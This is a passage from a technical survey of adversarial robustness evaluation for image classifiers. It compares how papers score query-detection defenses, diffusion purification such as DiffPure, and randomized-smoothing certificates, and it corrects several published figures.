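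Papers differ in how they treat an attack after the defense detects it. *Blacklight* (2020) assumes that attackers control many accounts and continue from another one after a ban. It reports an attack detection rate, the share of attacks that the defense detects before they succeed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) counts an attack as a failure as soon as it triggers the defense, and records how many queries it made before that. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, lets the attack continue after a detection and reports its success rate together with the average hit rate, the share of queries that the defense detects.

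Suppose an attack triggers its first alarm at query 50, triggers four alarms in all, and at query 700 submits an image that gets a wrong label without an alarm. The four rules describe this attack as follows.

| Rule | Verdict on the same attack |
|---|---|
| Accounts lost (Chen, Carlini and Wagner) | Success, at a cost of four accounts |
| Attack detection rate (*Blacklight*) | Detected |
| Any alarm is a failure (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*) | Failure, after about 50 queries |
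| Success rate and hit rate (Ali and colleagues) | Success, with a hit rate of 0.6% |

If attackers can continue after being detected, every attack can eventually succeed even when the detection rate is 100%. Counting any alarm as a failed attack makes sense only if the first alarm stops the attacker, for example because accounts are scarce. But scarce accounts may not be much of an obstacle to the better attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that some can succeed with as few as two or three accounts.

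Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put a price on the attacker's queries. Their flagged queries are the ones that a content filter labels as forbidden material, and the cost of an attack is

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here Q is the number of queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of a flagged one, which may get the account suspended. In their ImageNet test, one existing attack needed a median of 328 queries to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. At a tenth of a cent per query and a dollar per flag, the queries would cost 33 cents and the flags $244.

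They recommend reporting both flagged and unflagged query counts, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. One of their attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That attack is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

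Ali and colleagues tested three recent stateful defenses whose designers had reported that a leading attack never succeeded against them. They ran their attacks repeatedly from new random starting points, reasoning that a defense can't store queries forever, so an attacker can wait until it clears its records. They report a cumulative success rate, which counts an image as broken if any run succeeds.

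AdvQDet was the hardest defense to beat. It gives a suspicious query the label it stored for the most similar earlier one. On 200 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack succeeded on 21% in the first run and on 39% after nine restarts. The reported success rate after 21 restarts was 75.5%, but the budget had been raised to 0.09 by then, so that figure combines the effects of more restarts and larger changes to the images.

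Ten runs broke 39% of the images, compared with the 91% expected if every image had the same 21% chance in each run. The attack kept failing on many of the same images, so the first-run success rate is a poor guide to how many images repeated runs will break.

The difficulty of those ten runs depends on how the service responds to detections. The defense detected about 41% of the queries in the first run. Each run allowed 700 queries, so that is up to 280 detections per image. If the service banned an account for each detection, very few attackers could get enough accounts. AdvQDet doesn't ban anyone, so the attacker only gets a useless answer to each detected query. If the operator cleared the records every 24 hours, as proposed for another of the three defenses, and the attacker waited for each clearing, ten runs would take more than a week.

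These defenses can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it falsely flagged 91% of the 30 km/h speed limit signs and 16% of the stop signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these figures to 32% and 0.5%, but a higher threshold also lets an attacker submit more similar images without being detected.

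## How far do these choices move the reported robustness of one defense?

The 2022 paper introducing the DiffPure defense reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A later evaluation at the same budget reported 10.16%. The defense hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. Better methods of searching for altered images and different scoring rules each account for a large part of the drop.

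### Cleaning an image with noise

DiffPure cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. It starts by shrinking the image slightly towards grey and adding random noise:

$$\tilde{x}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 colour steps. The attacker may change each value by at most 8 colour steps, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 steps. At each step, it estimates the noise in the image, removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier then labels the result.

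Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that as the noise increased, accuracy on unaltered images kept falling, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell.

DiffPure cleans each image once and returns one label, so an altered image has a fooling probability. To raise that probability, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss through all 100 cleaning steps, and each step runs a large network. The obvious calculation takes too much memory. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card. Attackers have used four ways around this:

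- BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the cleaning normally but leaves it out of the gradient.
- The adjoint method solves a second equation to recover the gradient. It needs little memory but builds up numerical errors.
- A surrogate process replaces the 100 steps with a few larger ones and computes the gradient through those.
- Checkpointing stores the image after each step, then recomputes one step at a time on the way back. In principle, it gives the exact gradient.

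### Better searches

DiffPure's reported robustness of 70.64% came from running AutoAttack with adjoint gradients on 512 images, then cleaning each final image once and scoring the result. The classifier was WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained network of that type scored 63.38% under AutoAttack, so DiffPure seemed to be ahead.

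Lee and Kim used the same network and also tested 512 images. Projected gradient descent with EOT left 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with a surrogate process. They took 200 steps with 20 random draws per step and averaged five runs. AutoAttack, also run without adjoint gradients, left 63.60%, partly because of the flaw in how it chooses its final image. On a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, their stronger attack left 51.13%.

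*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) combined checkpointing with an extra loss that pushes the partly cleaned image away from the noisy image at the same stage. This gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps as well as at the end. In a later comparison, *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reported that the attack left 46.88% accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 with one run per image.

Liu and colleagues reported a higher accuracy under attack than Lee and Kim, 55.96% on 1,024 images with the same type of network. Their main attack used only 20 steps with ten draws per step. When they used 200 steps and 20 draws, as Lee and Kim had, accuracy fell to 48.93%. The length of the search therefore explains most of the difference between the two papers' results.

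Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over many draws can weaken an attack. If half the draws are vulnerable to one perturbation and half to another, the average direction may work on neither. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which draws share a weakness and gives them more weight. On 512 images with WideResNet-70-16, average robustness over ten runs was 42.54% under DiffHammer and 52.73% under a standard gradient attack.

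Kassis and colleagues used what they describe as the first reliable checkpointing code for these defenses. With WideResNet-28-10, their attack left a robust accuracy of 48.05% on 256 images, each scored by a single run. They present this as 14 points better than the 62.11% of Liu and colleagues, but that figure came from the flawed version of AutoAttack, and Liu and colleagues had already replaced it with 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues also quote 48.28% for Lee and Kim's attack, which is Lee and Kim's mean of 46.84% plus their standard deviation of 1.44. By this measure, the new attack did no better than the attacks of 2023, though it took only ten steps.

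| Evaluation | Network | Images | Rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | Mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues, short attack | WideResNet-28-10 | 1,024 | One run | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, long attack | WideResNet-28-10 | 1,024 | One run | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | 256 | One run | 48.05% |
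| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Mean of five runs | 51.13% |
| Wang and colleagues, standard attack | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Average of ten runs | 52.73% |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffHammer | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, standard attack | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Any-of-10 | 31.05% |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffHammer | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Any-of-10 | 22.66% |
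| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Any-of-10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Any-of-10 | 10.16% |

### The same attack under two rules

Under the standard attack of Wang and colleagues, average robustness was 52.73% and any-of-10 robustness was 31.05%, a difference of about 22 points. In the tests by Kassis and colleagues, robustness to AutoAttack with corrected gradients was 39.45% under a majority vote of ten and 17.19% under any-of-10, also a difference of about 22 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and eight runs per image, the robustness of two networks was 29.69% and 32.81% under a majority vote, but 12.11% and 21.09% when any error counted.

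The rule matters this much because so many altered images fool the defense on some runs but not on others. Wang and colleagues report that 46.3% of the images attacked against DiffPure did so. If that share comes from the same attack as their 22.66%, about 23% of images never fooled the defense in ten runs and about 31% always did. Only the remaining 46% can score differently under different rules. Any-of-10 counts them all as successful attacks, while the average gives them about 43% of full credit because the defense labelled them correctly on about 43% of runs.

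In the same paper, Wang and colleagues write that a single run per image overestimates robustness against ten attempts by 17.9 points, but they give the estimate as 41.7% and the true value as 59.6%. These numbers need correcting, because an overestimate can't be lower than the true value. Somebody probably added the 17.9 points instead of subtracting them, since subtracting gives 23.8%, close to the 22.66% in the paper's results table. Swapping the two numbers would make the true value 41.7%, which is far from the table's figure.

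### The same rule with better gradients

Under any-of-10, Wang and colleagues measured 31.05% robust accuracy against the standard full-gradient attack, while Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19%. Better gradients in the second test probably explain most of this 14-point difference, but Kassis and colleagues also used AutoAttack instead of projected gradient descent and tested 256 images instead of 512. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

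Two other comparisons keep the attack method the same. Correcting the gradients lowered any-of-10 robustness from 33.79% to 15.63% with the extra loss from DiffAttack, and from 22.66% to 10.16% with DiffHammer. The correction therefore seems to lower reported robustness by roughly 12 to 18 percentage points.

The published comparison differs for the standard attack because Kassis and colleagues appear to have swapped two of the older figures. They list 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP, a related defense that cleans each image four times and steers the result towards the original input. The table by Wang and colleagues lists 31.05% for DiffPure and 36.91% for GDMP. With the figures swapped back, the fall is 13.9 points instead of 19.7 for DiffPure, and 29.9 instead of 24.0 for GDMP.

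Kassis and colleagues found that small programming faults in earlier gradient code had large effects. DiffHammer's code cleaned the image in short steps but computed gradients as if each step were twice as long. In a test on one image, the resulting error was about as large as the gradient itself. Another fault can arise when the cleaning code and the gradient code round the time of each step differently. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, this mismatch also produced an error as large as the gradient. Each test used a single image, so the results show that these faults can ruin a gradient but not how often they did.

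Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selective weighting is unnecessary once the gradients are correct. Under a majority vote, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, it did clearly worse than the standard attack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.8%.

Under any-of-10, though, DiffHammer left 26 of the 256 DiffPure images unbroken and the standard attack left 44. That gap of 18 images is larger than chance would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues treat differences in this range as noise. It also fits DiffHammer's design. An attack that concentrates on the most vulnerable draws may turn an image that never fools the defense into one that fools it 30% of the time, which is usually enough to succeed under any-of-10 but rarely enough to change the result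 of a vote. The best attack against DiffPure may therefore depend on the rule for counting success.

### Any-of-10 without an attack

DiffPure sometimes mislabels unaltered images, so its accuracy drops under an any-of-10 rule, which counts an image as wrong if any of ten runs mislabels it. Wang and colleagues measured 90.98% average accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 76.56% under any-of-10, meaning that 23% of the images were mislabeled at least once. If every image had the same 9% chance of an error on each run, only 39% would have been labeled correctly in all ten, so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of images.

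Kassis and colleagues report an any-of-10 accuracy of 17.19% under attack, which should be compared with an any-of-10 accuracy without an attack. Wang and colleagues, who used the same type of network, measured that baseline at 76.56%, which means the attack lowered accuracy by about 59 points. Assuming that images which fail without an attack also fail with one, it broke about 78% of the images that would otherwise have survived. The clean accuracy of 89.06% that Kassis and colleagues report next to their result suggests a drop of 72 points, but it comes from one run per image.

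The baseline matters more on harder data. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure's accuracy without an attack was 53.18% on average and 26.52% under any-of-10. A standard attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the any-of-10 accuracy to 5.66%. Measured from 53.18%, that is a loss of 47.5 points, but more than half of it comes from switching to any-of-10 on unaltered images. On an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the baseline hardly matters, because accuracy without an attack was 97.03% on average and 95.31% under any-of-10.

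### Ten runs per step can mean a thousand attempts

Both teams count errors during the search as well as on the final image. Kassis and colleagues run the defense ten times at every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stop as soon as the attack meets the success rule. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that returns the lowest robustness reached at any step.

Wang and colleagues point out that each step uses new random draws, so the score at that step is unbiased. But taking the lowest score over many steps still favours lucky draws, as does stopping at the first error in AutoAttack. With ten runs at each of 100 steps, the result describes an attacker who may submit up to 1,000 slightly different images, and who is therefore much stronger than one with ten attempts.

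Majority-vote scores have the same problem. If an image has a 0.3 chance of fooling the classifier on each run, a majority vote over ten runs is wrong only about 5% of the time. But if the evaluator takes a new vote at each of 20 steps and stops at the first wrong one, the image counts as broken about 62% of the time.

When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of runs per step from 10 to 128, any-of-N robustness barely changed, from 17.19% to 17.58%. The defense must be very hard to fool on the surviving images, so the low score isn't an artefact of one particular number of runs. But the test doesn't measure how reliably the other 82% of images fool the defense, and re-running altered images in the 2026 MEFA framework gave higher accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that they do so reliably. Settling this would require fresh random draws on the final images.

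### The argument over which rule is right

Wang and colleagues justify the any-of-N criterion with the example of a login, where an attacker needs only one success. They advise the defender to run the defense on each image at least as many times as an attacker could try.

Kassis and colleagues reply that attackers can often make unlimited attempts, for example when sending spam or phishing messages. They conclude that a defense that cleans an image only once is unsound, and propose cleaning the image many times and returning the most common label. They want majority-vote robustness to become the standard score for these defenses.

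The proposal is a good change to the defense. With a majority vote over 10 cleaned copies, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under their attack. With 128 copies it kept 47.72%, even though the attack on the larger vote used better gradients. Cleaning 128 copies takes about 27 seconds on one high-end graphics card, against about 5 seconds for one copy. But a majority-vote score is weak evidence of how robust DiffPure is as its designers deployed it, since its users get the label from one cleaning.

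A majority vote over ten runs also does not solve the problem of unlimited attempts, because an image that fools the classifier 40% of the time still fools the vote about 17% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from voting. Lee and Kim combined up to 40 cleanings per answer, which raised accuracy on unaltered images but left robust accuracy about the same. Kassis and colleagues report a rise from 35.16% with one cleaning to 39.45% with ten. But their paper also gives 35.16% as the result of a different test, in which any error in 20 runs counted against the defense. The same is true of GDMP's single-cleaning score of 8.59%. In each case one of the two labels is probably wrong, so the single-cleaning scores are doubtful as a baseline.

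Kassis and colleagues also reject average robustness, arguing that a few fragile images can dominate it. This objection is weak because, with 256 images, each can lower the average by at most 0.39 points, the same as under a majority vote. The average is also the natural measure when the attacker is a bulk spammer.

Liu and colleagues use a third protocol, which Kassis and colleagues seem to misdescribe in their later paper. They say it runs the defense 20 times on the final image and counts the attack as successful if the defense fails in any run. Liu and colleagues write that they use the 20 runs to choose the candidate image with the lowest accuracy. Their results fit their own description, since the repaired AutoAttack left 56.25% robust accuracy and their ordinary gradient attack left 55.96%. If the first figure had counted any error in 20 runs, it should have been much lower than the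 second.

This undermines one of the largest improvements that Kassis and colleagues report. They ran what they took to be the same protocol, got 30.86% instead of 56.25%, and attributed the whole 25-point difference to their gradients. Part of that difference, perhaps most, probably comes from the stricter rule. The GDMP comparison has a further problem, because its older figure of 40.97% comes from the ordinary gradient attack, not the repaired AutoAttack.

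A deterministic classifier scores the same under every rule, so we can compare defenses with it without settling this argument. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network with 60.0% robust accuracy. Under the strongest attack for each rule, the combination scored 51.75% on average and 35.15% under any-of-10. Lee and Kim put a similar purifier in front of a network with 69.03% robust accuracy and measured 58.24%. In these tests, purification lowered the network's robust accuracy under every rule the evaluators used.

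### A defense that lost 90 points

Kassis and colleagues make their largest correction to MimicDiffusion's reported robustness. MimicDiffusion starts its cleaning from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the result, whereas DiffPure starts from a noisy version of the input. MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10.

The attacker's changes can affect the label only through the steering. The steering relies on the gradient of a distance between two images, so the attacker needs the gradient of that gradient, which standard software doesn't keep by default. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original tests therefore never used a meaningful gradient.

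With the missing gradients restored and 128 runs per image, AutoAttack left robustness at 2.73% under any-of-128 and 25.78% under a majority vote, so the choice of rule changes the result by 23 points. Even the majority vote, the more lenient rule, puts robustness 67 points below the original 92.67%. Average robustness, the measure closest to the original test, can't be much higher than 63%, because majority-vote robustness is at least twice the average minus 100%. Better gradients therefore account for at least about 30 points of the fall, and probably far more.

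### An attack with a different budget

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that defeats DiffPure even with a vote of 128, by changing what the attacker may do to the image. Ordinary attacks alter each pixel separately, and the defense's noise can mask such fine detail. The new attack makes smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of those around it, with weights that vary by pixel, and also changes the image directly. A gradient search chooses the weights and the direct changes.

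The attack keeps the altered image within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 of the original, instead of using an ℓ∞ budget. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and is meant to track how similar people find them. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure kept 3.13% accuracy against this attack, compared with 47.72% against the ℓ∞ attack with the same number of votes. All the ImageNet classifiers tested kept less than 1%.

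The rule is the same in both tests, so the 45-point difference comes from the new perturbation budget and the search that uses it. The 3.13% doesn't replace the 47.72% as an estimate of robustness at 8/255, because the new images may exceed that limit. How much the 3.13% should worry a defender depends on whether people would notice the changes to the images. Kassis and colleagues took their 0.05 threshold from earlier work and published example images, but didn't run a study with human viewers.

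They did reject another attack, StAdv, on these grounds. It alters images without an ℓ∞ limit and also defeated every system they tried, but it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures.

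## How do certified defenses count random votes and abstentions?

Every robust accuracy figure for DiffPure came from an attack, so a better attack could lower it. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to an image within a stated distance alters its label. The proof requires a definition of the label, which isn't obvious when a classifier votes over randomly perturbed copies of the image and sometimes abstains, as randomized smoothing does. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest distance that can be guaranteed for this method from the vote shares alone.

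### The ideal classifier and the sampled one

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network f and adds Gaussian noise Z, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{Z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+Z)=c\big]$$

Although this definition involves noise, g is deterministic. The probabilities are fixed for each image, so an image always gets the same label. g also never abstains, though Cohen and colleagues leave it undefined on exact ties.

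Nobody can run g on a real network, because that would take the exact probabilities over all possible noise. A deployed service estimates the answer from n noisy copies instead, which makes it random and lets it return ⊥. It works as follows:

1. Add fresh noise to n copies of the image and run f on each.
2. Count the votes for the two most common labels.
3. Work out how often fair coin flips, one for each of those votes, would split at least this unevenly in either direction.
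4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise return ⊥.

Suppose n = 100, α = 0.001 and every vote is for penguin or chihuahua. A hundred fair coin flips split 60 to 40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time, which is more than α, so the service abstains on a 60 to 40 vote. It answers on a 70 to 30 vote, because flips split at least that unevenly only 0.008% of the time. The minimum for an answer is 67 votes for one label. Votes for other labels don't enter the test, so 40 votes for penguin, 10 for chihuahua and 50 scattered over other classes also produce an answer.

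With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or returns g(x). This doesn't make α the error rate, because g itself can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues ran the procedure on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Votes per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Essentially all the wrong answers were g's own mistakes, not random errors in the vote. Extra votes mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. An evaluator who left out the abstentions would therefore get 74% accuracy for 100 votes and 70% for 10,000, and would rank the two versions in the wrong order.

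### From votes to a radius

Suppose f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies "penguin". When the attacker changes the image by δ, all its noisy copies shift by δ too. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network, among all those with this share, would lose the most votes. It is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift, and its share falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

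where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Penguin" keeps more than half the votes as long as the change is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The argument holds for any f, so it works for networks of any size. If p_A is 0.9, the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of 1.28σ from the image.

Since p_A is unknown, the certification procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then 100,000 new ones to count votes for that label. Using new copies avoids the bias of choosing a label and counting its votes on the same copies. From the count, the procedure computes a lower confidence bound, a number that falls below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the procedure returns the label and the radius R calculated from the bound. Otherwise it abstains.

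With 70 votes out of 100, the bound is about 0.54 and the radius 0.11σ. With 70,000 out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.695 and the radius 0.51σ. The image with 40 votes for penguin and 10 for chihuahua gets an answer but no certificate, because its bound is below 1/2. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also certifies an image if the leading label's lower bound within the radius exceeds every other label's upper bound, which can certify some images whose bound is below 1/2.

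Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p_A. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

At α = 0.001, the limit is 1.5σ for 100 votes, 3.2σ for 10,000, 3.8σ for 100,000 and only 4.3σ for a million. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise. The table shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 votes per image.

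| Noise σ | Largest possible radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, not from successful attacks. The paper's summary table also contains a misprint. It lists 19% on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for the network with σ = 0.5, which cannot certify a radius above 1.9. In the detailed results, the 19% appears under σ = 1.0.

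### Abstentions as failures

The percentages in that table are certified accuracy. For m test images and a radius r, it is

$$\mathrm{CA}_r=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the procedure returns label } y_i \text{ with a radius of at least } r\big]$$

An abstention adds nothing to the sum, just like a wrong label. If abstentions counted as successes, a defense that never classified an image would score 100%. For example, with nine votes and α = 0.001, the procedure abstains on every image, because even a unanimous vote leaves the bound at 0.46.

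The label has to be correct as well as certified, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) includes both conditions in its definition of verified robust accuracy, and gives 78.1% as the best figure for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. Abstention is different for ordinary deterministic networks, because the verifier program may fail to find a proof of robustness but the network still labels every image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts the share of images for which the verifier finds a proof.

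Free rejection counts refusing an altered image as a success for the defense, whereas certified accuracy requires the correct label everywhere within the radius, so the same network can score very differently on the two measures. On ImageNet, the network with σ = 0.25 has 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and, because of the limit, 0% at 1.0. Suppose the service certifies every incoming image and refuses those with a radius below 0.5, which is Tramèr's way of turning a classifier into a detector that is robust at twice the radius. Apart from rare errors in the vote, the network then scores about 49% at radius 1.0 under free rejection, while the best network has 37% certified accuracy at that radius. The conversion takes 110 seconds of computation per image.

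Some evaluations need both conventions. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers leak about its inputs, reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When it tests the defense against attacks, it requires the classifier to return a label every time, so that an attack cannot fail merely because the model abstained.

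### What the error level covers

The error level α applies to one run of a procedure, so certifying with α = 0.001 means that each image on which g isn't robust has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate. We should therefore expect at most 0.5 false certificates among the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues tested. They also derive a correction that turns the measured score into a lower bound on the true one. For a measured score of 49% on 500 images, the bound is about 48% with 99.9% confidence. They call the difference negligible and leave the correction out of their main results. Testing only 500 images adds a larger uncertainty of about four points either way.

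A true certificate guarantees g's answer for every altered image within the radius, however many the attacker tries. But the deployed service draws new noise for each query, and α limits the chance of a wrong answer on each query separately. The worst case is an altered image at the edge of g's robust region, where penguin and chihuahua each get half the votes on average. With 100 votes, the service abstains on 99.9% of queries and answers "chihuahua" on 0.044%. An attacker who submits this image 1,000 times has a 35% chance of getting at least one "chihuahua". More votes per query don't help at an exact tie, because α sets the rate of wrong answers. Lucas and colleagues exploit this weakness by resubmitting images.

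Well inside the certified radius, wrong answers are very rare. If "penguin" still has a 60% share, the chance that "chihuahua" gets 67 votes is less than one in a million.

### Refusals inside the certified radius

Attackers can cause abstentions far more easily than wrong labels. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the service abstain at a high rate with a change slightly smaller than the radius within which g is robust.

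An image with p_A = 0.9 has a certified radius of 1.28σ. If f is the worst-case network from the proof, an attacker who moves the image by 1.03σ cuts the penguin share to 0.6. The ideal classifier g still returns "penguin", and the certificate still holds, but a service that takes 100 votes per query now abstains on about 91% of queries. With 1,000 votes, it would abstain on only 0.1%.

What the attacker gains from this depends on how the service responds to a refusal. The attacker gains nothing at a login, but in a car a refusal might trigger an emergency stop. Certified accuracy doesn't measure this gain, because evaluators certify the unaltered image with 100,000 votes and never run the procedure that uses fewer votes on altered images.

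Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a margin over the others. The formula above gives one directly. If the service answers reliably whenever the leading label's share is at least q, it does so for every change up to

$$R_q=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

To answer at least 99% of the time, a service needs q of about 0.77 with 100 votes and 0.59 with 1,000. For a defender who can't accept refusals, the radius for the image with p_A = 0.9 therefore shrinks from 1.28σ to 0.55σ with 100 votes and to 1.06σ with 1,000.

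### Certifying that every input is labelled correctly or refused

Refusals can also be part of what a defense proves. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, gave a deterministic network an extra "abstain" output and trained it so that a verifier could prove a weaker property. Within the budget, every version of the image must get either the correct label or ⊥. If s_c is the network's score for class c, the verifier has to show that

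$$\max\big(s_y(x'),\,s_\bot(x')\big)\ge s_k(x')\quad\text{for every wrong label } k \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

The verifier uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit in the network can reach. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to prove a true statement but never proves a false one.

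The maximum makes the proof harder because the correct label may win on some of the altered images the budget allows and "abstain" on others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a weighted average. Suppose "penguin" beats "chihuahua" by 2 points on some altered images and loses by 1 on the rest, while "abstain" does the reverse. With equal weights, their average lead is 0.5 on every image, so at least one of them beats "chihuahua" on each image. The verifier searches for weights that make the proof work.

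Baharlouei and colleagues also used several abstain outputs, because a single one may not cover all the altered images. In their one-dimensional example, real data cluster around 0 and altered data around −10 and +10. A linear detector with one abstain output can cut off only one side and has an error rate of about 34%. Adding a second abstain output lowers the error rate to below 10%.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets. Standard error is the share of unaltered images that the network doesn't label correctly, including those it abstains on. Verified error is the share of images for which the verifier couldn't prove the property.

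| Network | Standard error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Standard error, 16/255 | Verified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain output | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One abstain output (Sheikholeslami and colleagues) | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain outputs | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| Several abstain outputs, tighter verifier | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

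These 2023 figures still seem to be the best for certified detection. In the last row, the verified error at 16/255 is lower than the standard error, which would be impossible for a network that always answers, since the unaltered image is itself within the budget. It is possible here because refusing an unaltered image counts as a standard error but satisfies the verified property. The gap means the network refuses at least 3.4% of unaltered images. Tramèr's rule counts these refusals as errors, so the error at 16/255 is at least 66.25%, and the robust accuracy with detection is at most 33.75% instead of 37.19%.

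The 57.55% verified error at 8/255 also needs some caution. In a separate test at the same budget, Baharlouei and colleagues report that a gradient attack succeeded on 60.29% of images against their network, which had a standard error of 56.44%. An attack can't succeed more often than the verified error if the network and scoring rule are the same, so either the two tests used different networks or rules, or one of the figures is wrong.
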